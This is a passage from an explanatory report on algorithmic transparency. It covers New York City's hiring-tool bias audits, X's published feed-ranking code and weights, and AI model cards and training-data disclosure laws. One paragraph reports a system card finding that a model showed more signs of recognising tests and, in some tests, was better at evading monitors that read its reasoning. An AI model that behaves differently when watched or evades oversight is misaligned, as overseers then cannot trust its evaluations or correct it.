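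The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The researchers suspect, with some evidence, that employers with worse results withheld them. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

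Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold low ratios. The researchers put the maximum fine for publishing nothing at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. But the 386 ratios came from only 13 different reports, too few to establish how common such withholding is.

### Disparities without the model

The results look worse for employers in the later, larger collection, where Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits. This does not contradict the earlier count, because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

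That result is a good argument for the New York approach. Employers published evidence of possible discrimination without revealing any code, and people could read it without understanding the models. The software companies kept their trade secrets, as they would under proposals to publish error rates but show code only to regulators. Outcome statistics also work for models too complicated to explain, and they measure what happened to people rather than what the builders intended.

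However, the researchers who exposed the American health-care algorithm could compare its scores with how ill the patients were. The required audits include no equivalent measure, such as how well people later did the job. A low ratio is a reason to ask whether the employer's criteria are relevant to the work, but the audit can't answer this. A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the tool picks good employees, because a tool that selected people at random would also score near 1.

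The figures are also less useful to job seekers, whom the law was partly written to help. A candidate who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 for their group might want to avoid it, but employers do not have to publish the same figure for their human recruiters, who might be worse.

### What auditors and employers say

Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the law's purpose but thought it worked badly. One compared it to a first pancake, which always comes out awful but has to be made before the others. Several said the audits had started useful conversations inside companies. One said the report gave staff a single document about the system and a vocabulary for discussing it. Another said it encouraged ordinary employees to have a say in how their company used AI. If so, the law may be prompting employers to examine their choices even though it doesn't require them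 to publish those choices.

The auditors' main practical complaint was that data was hard to get. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but the companies that sell the software usually hold the data, and some cited confidentiality agreements or trade secrets as reasons not to share it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a seller. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed this made bias impossible. One client without any data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men and half women.

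Auditors also worried that the results were easy to manipulate. One said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city gives so little guidance on which records to use. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had warned in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated* that the law defined the impact ratio but not what makes an audit adequate. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the final rules still leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas, describe the required tests as a minimum in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* and see problems with the data, the range of groups and the ratio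 itself.

The requirement that auditors be independent is also loose. An auditor must not work for the employer or the software company, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool, but the city does not approve or register auditors. Some interviewees said that early audits had come from another department of the same employer, which seems to conflict with the rule.

One statistical objection to the New York rule favours employers. Analysts of discrimination traditionally choose which groups to compare before looking at the results, but the rule requires auditors to compare every group with whichever did best. With fourteen combinations of sex and race, a small group can have the highest rate by chance and make all the others look disadvantaged. In the city's "culture fit" example, one of the two top groups has only four people, three of whom scored above the median.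 Auditors also apply the rule inconsistently. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if auditors always compare groups with the highest one.

In their comments on the draft rules, employers and software companies wrote more about the burden of complying than about statistics. One company argued that ten days' notice would slow hiring, and another wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team.

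### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department waited for complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline advised one caller to complain to the very employer that was supposedly breaking the law. (They work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits and so has a commercial interest in enforcement.)

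The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Neither count includes employers that published nothing.

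The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits, help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

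*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been the department's commissioner for about ten months. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities, and the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a Research and Analytics Division. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

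The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described the city as building a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers. The department's larger staff could now look for employers that use these tools without publishing an audit, but it is unclear whether Levine has reversed the department's earlier refusal to do so.

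## Social media: ad explanations and the published code of X's feed

New York's hiring audits report how a tool's results differ between groups, but not how the tool works. Social media companies have tried two other kinds of disclosure. Facebook tells users why they saw a particular ad, and X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that ranks the posts in its feed.

### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

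Advertisers on Facebook can choose their audience by age, location, interests and many other attributes. Users can click "Why am I seeing this ad?" to read a short explanation.

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, tested these explanations by running their own ads and comparing the targeting they had chosen with what Facebook told the people who saw the ads. The explanations were often incomplete. Facebook named at most one of the attributes the researchers had chosen, and it tended to be the one that the most users shared. An advertiser targeting people with a particular illness could therefore add a second condition that nearly everyone meets, such as owning a mobile phone, and the explanation might mention only the phone.

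Some explanations were also misleading. Facebook added that there might be other reasons for the ad, and Quartz reported that these could include a location the researchers had not specified. Facebook replied that it reviews every ad before approving it and aims to use that review to catch advertisers who try to disguise their targeting.

Since then, advertisers have left more of the targeting to Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta now relies more on its own models to find people likely to respond, partly because Apple restricted tracking on its phones. In February 2023, Meta added information that the 2018 explanation left out, a summary of the user's activity, on and off its services, that may have informed those models. But Meta may still show an ad to only one of two people who fit the advertiser's conditions and have similar activity. To explain why, it would have to tell them what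 its model was predicting, such as a click or a purchase, and how they compared with other people the ad could have reached.

### How a feed gets its order

X assembles its "For You" feed when a user opens the app. In the version described in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't follow. Models then predict how the user would react to each post. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in ads and other items.

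The predictions become a ranking through a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action, such as liking the post or replying to it, and each w is that action's weight. A neural network learns to make the predictions from past behaviour. People at the company set the weights, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call a judgment made by the platform. A feed has many targets, whereas the French agency had only one, the 600-euro overpayment. The weights determine how much each target counts.

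Twitter's March 2023 weights included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet (now a repost) and 13.5 for a reply. In August 2026, X published a new set that kept the first two weights but lowered the weight for a reply to 5. The table applies both sets to two invented posts competing for the same user's attention. Post A is a provocative question, and post B is a holiday photograph.

| | Post A | Post B |
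|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 4% | 20% |
| Probability of a repost | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of a reply | 2% | 0.5% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.130 | 0.175 |

With the 2023 weights, post A, the question, scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.300 and comes first. With the newer weights, post B, the photograph, comes first. Both versions also score other actions, which this example leaves out. If a user had asked in 2023 why the question came first, X could have truthfully answered that similar users often reply to such posts. That would still be true in 2026, when the photograph comes first.

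X has explained that its weights multiply the predicted probabilities of actions such as likes and reports, not their counts, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. Some users had concluded from the August 2026 weight for reporting a post, −234, that one report cancels out 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. According to the article, X also said that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. At a thousand to one, the possibility of a report subtracts less than half as much as the possibility of a like adds.

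A weight therefore reflects both how much X values an action and a correction for how rare the action is. Muting an author has a weight of −58.8 and blocking one −31.2, although blocking is more drastic. People may mute less often, or X may consider a mute a better sign of a bad recommendation; the weights are compatible with either explanation.

### Twitter's release of March 2023

Twitter published its code in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, and said that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The components X lists in the repository cover nearly the whole path from candidate posts to finished feed, including filters and models for detecting abuse. The action weights were in a separate repository.

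The release of the feed's code did not include the trained neural network or the data behind it. Readers knew that a reply counted 13.5 times as much as a retweet, but could not calculate how likely anyone was to reply. Solomon Messing, a data scientist writing for New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), found that key parameters and sets of variables were also missing or described only in the abstract. (He wrote that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but under the published weights it was worth 27 likes.) One critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called the release a "political declaration".

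The code exposed at least one choice that Twitter had not advertised. The ranking formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University pointed out that Twitter's subscription page mentioned priority for subscribers' replies but not for their ordinary posts. The institute also warned against concluding that subscribers reached two to four times as many people. A higher score brings a post more views and therefore more reactions, which change later predictions, so the gain in reach could be smaller or larger. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

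X rarely updated this code, but Social Media Today is wrong to write that it never did. In 2025, X added 65,319 lines in a single change, which brought its language model Grok into moderation and ranking.

Bekavac and Mayer audited this 2025 version, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and followed each decision back through the code until they reached either its origin or a gap. They found 13 gaps in the code that actually runs, where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. They sorted components by how much an outsider can learn about them:

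| What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation to between 0 and 100 |
| The rule, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the user does not follow, set to 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| Only that the code asks another system for an answer | The labels that Grok attaches to each post |
| Only a name | The list of "evergreen" content |

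Most of the components that filter and rank posts belonged in the last two rows, and the arrival of Grok made this worse. The repository also contained code that the current system no longer used, with 36 references to unpublished settings. An auditor who did not check which code still ran would have counted those references as gaps too, or spent time studying an outdated version of the feed.

### The releases of 2026

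On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new version of the code within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January, PPC Land (2026) reports. X had replaced most of the old system with a Grok-based model that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. According to X's introduction to the repository (2026), engineers had removed every variable they had designed by hand. The introduction gave the weighted sum but not the weights. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that the release would bring clarity, since the training data and the final model were missing.

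The promised schedule would have produced four updates by mid-May, but a copy of the repository from that time lists one, dated 15 May. It added code for placing ads, programs that classify posts as spam or rule-breaking, and a small trained model that outsiders could run. The largest release followed on 13 August.

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
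| Trained model | No | No | A small version | Code to train and run it, but not the live model |
| Training data | No | No | No | Synthetic data only |
| Rules for hiding posts | In part | Only the step that applies them | Only the step that applies them | Most of them |

X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5 at some point between two releases more than three years apart. Because of this gap, shown in the first row, outside researchers can't tell from the releases when the change happened.

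*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, details the adjustments that the August release also makes after the weighted sum. When several posts by one author compete for places, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25% for later posts. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Bekavac and Mayer had found the same value in the 2025 code but couldn't tell whether X used it. If two people follow each other, the weight of a reply by one to the other's original post rises from 5 to 20. Post A in the example above would then score 0.430 instead of 0.130 and again rank above the photograph.

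A separate set of rules determines whether a user can see a post at all. A post that X's broadest spam detector has flagged can reach the author's followers but not strangers. This may explain why some authors keep their regular audience but suddenly stop gaining new readers, which many call a shadow ban. X is testing a tool called "Under the Hood" that lets some users download a summary of the labels applied to their account and posts in the past month. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that users need at least ten posts in that month. The summary can show an author that X labelled a post as spam, which is more than most platforms offer. However, some of the cut-offs at which a label takes effect appear in the code only as 9.99, apparently a placeholder.

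X has now stated most of the weights and adjustments behind its ranking, but it has given reasons for few of them. The comment about rare actions partly explains why a report has such a large weight. A filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections comes with the text of the law that required it, so the reason for it is clear. X gives no such reason for weighting a copied link at 20, four times as much as a reply, or for deciding that replies had counted for too much. X evidently runs experiments, because some settings for promoting little-known authors vary between test groups, but neither Antipov nor the blogger describes any published results.

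Outsiders also have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release covered only the feed. X let some academics, whom it did not name, see the ranking code beforehand, but reading the code could not confirm that the live system used it.

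### What outsiders could find out, and what took an experiment

Li and Gao used the 2023 formula to ask whether the feed's design helps misinformation spread. They rebuilt the ranking system, fitted it to posts about the 2024 US election, and simulated how posts would spread under different scoring rules. They classified each post by the reliability of the websites it linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement with unreliable posts and 46.4% with reliable ones.

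Because the formula adds up predicted engagement, many likes can make up for a lack of replies. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable posts and sometimes increased it. A different kind of formula, which held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies or quotes, did help. This tested a more basic design choice than the weights, and it required only the published formula and some public posts. But the result comes from a simulation and depends on treating replies as a sign of thought, which many X users will doubt.

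Researchers could not answer other questions from the code. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) explains that the information Twitter had released was not enough to reproduce the neural network at the centre of the ranking. The study instead used the number of times users had seen each post over two weeks in January 2023. Twitter was then the only platform that supplied such counts to outside programs.

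The best evidence on political bias came from inside the company, before it published any code. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by researchers at Twitter and elsewhere, used a long-running experiment in which nearly two million daily users, chosen at random, got a chronological feed without personalised ranking. The researchers compared them with other users to measure how much more widely the algorithm spread politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left. No one could have worked this out from a list of weights for likes and replies, because it depends on which users react to which posts.

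That experiment switched the whole algorithm on or off, so it could not identify which part caused the difference. Li and Gao could change one part at a time, but only for simulated users. Only X can change one part at a time for real users. It could take a random sample of users, weight replies at 13.5 for half of them and at 5 for the other half, and publish what each group saw. It may well have run a similar test before it changed the weight.

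### The duty to state the "main parameters"

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. X's code mostly lacks those reasons, but X has published numbers that Article 27 does not require. A platform could comply by explaining, for example, that it counts replies more than likes because it wants conversation. It would not have to explain how much more, or what it had tried before.

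The largest platforms, with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of the feed that is not based on profiling. Regulators can demand that they explain the design and logic of their systems, and approved researchers can ask for non-public data to study risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer note that the act does not mention giving these researchers source code, but does not rule it out.

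There is little evidence on how well platforms meet the duty in Article 27. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) covers 210 notices, menus and settings that explain or disclose something about the algorithms in the apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. It did not check whether the explanations were true or satisfied the law. Only 9% of the items about recommendations appeared beside the content itself, and the rest were in menus, settings or help pages. Just 2% offered a way to object, and 7% linked to anything a user could check, such as a history or a public archive, compared with 25% of the items about ads.

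Enforcement has concentrated on other duties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros over its paid check marks, its archive of ads and researchers' access to data. It has also opened an investigation into the risks of using Grok in the EU. Those cases could reveal a good deal about X's systems, but the fine offers platforms little guidance on how specific their reasons must be under Article 27.

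Users seem to want something close to what Article 27 describes. For *This is Transparency to Me*, Luria (2022) interviewed 30 social media users for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, and asked them to help design a report on recommendations. They wanted platforms to explain the choices they had made and how these would affect users, and to avoid phrases like "to improve user experiences". They were also keen on designs that let them change part of the algorithm and see what happened, which would allow them to test a choice for themselves. Thirty interviews can suggest ideas but can't show how common these preferences are.

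### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

Luria lists the reasons platforms have given for not explaining their systems: spammers and trolls would exploit the details, competitors would copy them, and the companies do not always understand their own algorithms.

X's release is a partial test of the fear that publishing a ranking system makes it easier to manipulate. X has published its weights, including the very large one for reports, and argues that organised groups cannot easily abuse them. X says a report mainly affects what people with similar behaviour see, and counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their own feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore achieve little. The blogger reasonably cautions that mass reports might still influence moderation or later training, which the formula does not cover. No one appears to have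 measured whether manipulation rose after August.

This concern applies to some of what X held back. A spammer who knew the exact cut-off of a spam filter could stay just below it. But the concern does not apply to the reasons for the weights or the results of past experiments. Someone who learned that X lowered the weight of replies because, say, the old weight had rewarded quarrels could not deceive the system any better than someone who knew only the weight.

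The worry that disclosure helps competitors looks weaker, at least for the formula. X published the code under a licence that lets others reuse it, but kept the live model and the data, which a rival would find much harder to replace. When companies do not understand their own systems, that is a reason to let more people examine them.

Platforms also change their feeds constantly, so any description soon goes out of date. The French benefits agency keeps its weights fixed for years, so a single table is enough to describe its model. To keep a description of its feed current, X would have to publish every change with its date. X has shown that this is possible, because the August code documents the full history of the extra weight for people who follow each other. X's cut to the weight of replies affected far more posts, but users have only the old and new numbers for it.

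## What AI companies publish about how language models are made

Staff at X set the main weights in the feed's formula themselves, so publishing those weights reveals some of their decisions. A computer calculates a large language model's billions of weights from text. Some companies let anyone download these weights, but nobody can tell from them what the companies' staff decided. Outsiders depend on what companies write about their models, such as model cards, summaries of training data and rules of behaviour, and occasionally on a report by an independent assessor.

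### The choices behind a language model

Staff first choose what text to collect. They can copy web pages with a program called a crawler, license articles from publishers, use customers' conversations, pay people to write examples, or generate text with another model. They then filter the collection, for instance by removing duplicates, spam and pages they consider harmful. A computer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in the remaining text.

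Staff also decide how much of each source to use. Suppose a company has 900 billion tokens of web text, 100 billion tokens of computer code, and the budget to train on a trillion tokens. If it uses everything once, code makes up 10% of the training. If it drops 200 billion tokens of web text and uses the code three times, code makes up 30%. Both models would have the same list of sources, but the second would probably write better programs and know less about whatever was on the dropped pages.

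The company then teaches the model which answers are good. In one common method, raters compare two answers to the same question, and the company fits a second model that gives each answer a score, r, so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If raters prefer a cautious answer, A, to a frank one, B, 75% of the time, A's score will be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, and further training will make the model more cautious. If their instructions had favoured frankness and they had preferred B 75% of the time, the same procedure would have made the model franker. Companies can also write principles and have a model judge the answers by them. The instructions or principles have the same role as the target in a risk score.

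Finally, managers decide which test results would delay or block a release. For example, they set a limit on how much help a model may give with making a biological weapon.

### From model cards to system cards

In October 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a model card with each model, giving test results separately for different groups of people. One example card gave error rates by age and sex for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The researchers accepted that some companies would keep their training data secret, and asked those companies to publish basic details about it.

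The format spread after Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares such cards with what ethicists and regulators recommend. It checks ten cards against 43 requirements, compiled mainly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, but none explained how the developers protected the model from outside attack or protected the privacy of people in the data. The paper concludes that developers concentrate on capabilities and reliability and neglect fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

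Ten cards are a small sample, and the study recorded only whether a card covered a subject. A developer could meet the requirement on data by describing a dataset without explaining why they chose it.

Companies now publish system cards for their best-known models. These also cover the safeguards around a model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The company gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method in the accompanying technical report, citing competition and safety.

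System cards have since become longer and often contain awkward results. In November 2026, according to excerpts quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, but they don't show which training decisions caused this behavior.

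### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic survey of what companies disclose is an annual index of foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted a report on their flagship model. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then clarify their practices or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

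The final average was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power that went into their models and about what happened after release.

| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and subjects of the training data, and access to it | 15% |
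| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power and its environmental effects | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored nothing on the first subject. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Companies were more open about tests. Twelve published results on what their models can do, and seven published the levels of risk they would consider unacceptable. But only four published results on risks when they released the model, and only three reported how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data, although a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill.

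The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this overstates how much disclosure declined. Wan and colleagues changed most of the 100 indicators, leaving only nine as they were and introducing 55 new ones, and they deliberately made some stricter. They also scored several companies for the first time. In 2024 every company in the index had submitted its own report. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, also warns that the criteria changed when it reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025.

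Most of the indicators measure whether a company states a fact. A few also require reasons, such as the purpose of each filtering step, and one requires evidence that safeguards work. No indicator covers the sources a company considered and rejected, so a company could get a perfect score without telling readers why it chose its data.

IBM's report suggests how much these choices matter. The company estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final run of pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Most companies disclose little about data processing, which was IBM's largest expense. But Granite is a small model, and Wan and colleagues found that the companies that probably used the most computing power were the most secretive about it.

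### Two laws on training data

California and the European Union now require companies to publish summaries of their training data. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022, whether free or paid. The law requires "a high-level summary of the datasets" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). It lists 12 topics for the summary, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

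The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Any format, on the company's website | A standard form |
| Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the most heavily crawled websites; mostly general descriptions of other data |
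| Amount | The number of data points, as a range or estimate | Broad ranges for text, images and other types |
| Copyright | Whether the data include protected works, and whether the company bought or licensed the data | How the company respects owners who opt out |
| Reasons | How the data serve the system's purpose, and why the company cleaned or processed them | No general requirement |

The EU's form is more specific about sources. A company must list the top 10% of the websites it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each, though small companies can list fewer. The owner of a large news site could therefore look for it on the list, but a small blog would probably not be there. California's law requires companies to give more reasons, but they can answer in general terms. Neither law requires a company to describe what it left out or how many times it used each source in training.

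*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how California's requirements became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Industry groups objected that the bill's terms were vague and that it threatened trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges in place of exact numbers, and limited the law to generative AI.

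### What the companies filed

The first filings were as general as the law allows, and possibly too general to comply with it. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic followed the law's phrase "high-level summary" closely and did not describe individual datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their filings on these two.

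OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short web page that covers its systems as a group. Google's statement is similarly short and covers services including Search, YouTube and Gemini. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's topics one by one. The table lists some of the companies' answers and what each leaves unspecified.

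| Topic in the law | What a company wrote | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | OpenAI uses public data, partners' data, information from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data | Which websites and partners it chose, and which it turned down |
| Amount | OpenAI's datasets contain "trillions of tokens" | How much came from each source |
| Purpose | Inflection AI's data further its mission to "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)" | What any one dataset contributes |
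| Copyright | Google's datasets may include protected works, which it uses under licences or "pursuant to law" | Whose works these are, and which of them it licensed |
| Personal information | Google's datasets include some; OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | What kind remains, and what the filters remove |

A company could give OpenAI's answer about sources whether it removed every online forum from its data or used forums three times over. In the filings, companies come closest to giving reasons in their answers about purpose, but those answers would fit almost any text. For example, OpenAI wrote that data help its systems "better understand human language and the world", which is true of both cookbooks and medical journals.

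Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's filing the most detailed of the three from large companies. Anthropic attempts to cover every topic in the law and includes some information on how it acquired and processed its data. But the researchers found none of the three filings specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to change how companies train models.

OpenAI has also completed the EU's form for individual models, so readers can at least compare one model with another. It dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, a few days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The timing suggests the prospect of fines had some effect. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which followed on 2 September, OpenAI wrote that its information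 on the types and quantities of data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Unless OpenAI updates the form, readers will not learn from it whether the data changed between releases.

The public has learned more from a leak about which websites a company trusts. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes lists of approved and forbidden sites for work on Anthropic's model Claude, and attributes the leak to weak security at outside contractors. Such lists show what people included and excluded, but not necessarily why.

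### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these rest on three fallacies, which they call gaps. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of Shen's co-authors, also work on the transparency index, but in this paper they are more doubtful about what disclosure can achieve.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies publish. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular drawing needs a yes or no answer about that drawing. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no current law requires it. Someone checking whether the data represent the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. The gap is evident in the filings. Google admits that its data may include protected works, which gives the illustrator nothing to act on, although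 Popular AI points out that a summary might at least provide a source and a period to investigate.

A researcher with the whole dataset could compare it with the open web and work out roughly what the filters had removed, but not why the company chose those filters. Shen and colleagues also note that developers can design the algorithm to give some examples more weight during training, and no transparency rule covers this. A model can therefore treat people fairly or unfairly whether or not its data is representative.

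The enforcement gap is about whether companies publish what they must and whether what they publish is true. Campaigners often compare data summaries to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues look at how American food labels have worked. In random samples in 1994, regulators found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

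AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The likely route is California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas EU fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. By comparison, Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, as much as the maximum California penalty for 600,000 violations. A company may sensibly risk a penalty for publishing too little rather than give authors evidence for a lawsuit.

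The publication record looks better than this argument predicts, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted something. The accuracy of their filings is harder to judge. A model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it, and it can reproduce a passage it never saw by combining fragments of others, so outsiders cannot reliably check a filing by questioning the model. Even courts struggle to judge whether a company's disclosures are accurate. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, which the judge told its lawyers "seems rather fanciful to me".

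The third gap, the impact gap, is between publishing information and changing what anyone does. When American food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. Google's "may include" resembles such a label because it is safe to write and probably true of anyone who copies large parts of the web. Customers who object to it may find that every good model has the same problem. But Shen and colleagues were predicting this gap, since they wrote only weeks after the law took effect. No one appears to have measured whether the filings have since changed what companies collect or what customers choose.

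### xAI's lawsuit against California

The strongest opposition to AB 2013 has come from xAI, the company behind X and the chatbot Grok. Three days before the law took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak, taking its trade secrets and applying a law too vague to follow.

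Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that on 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than political speech.

xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's reply that openness serves "an important governmental interest". According to Popular AI, California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and see where biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the law, which argues that large technology companies control access to information about systems that the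 public increasingly depends on.

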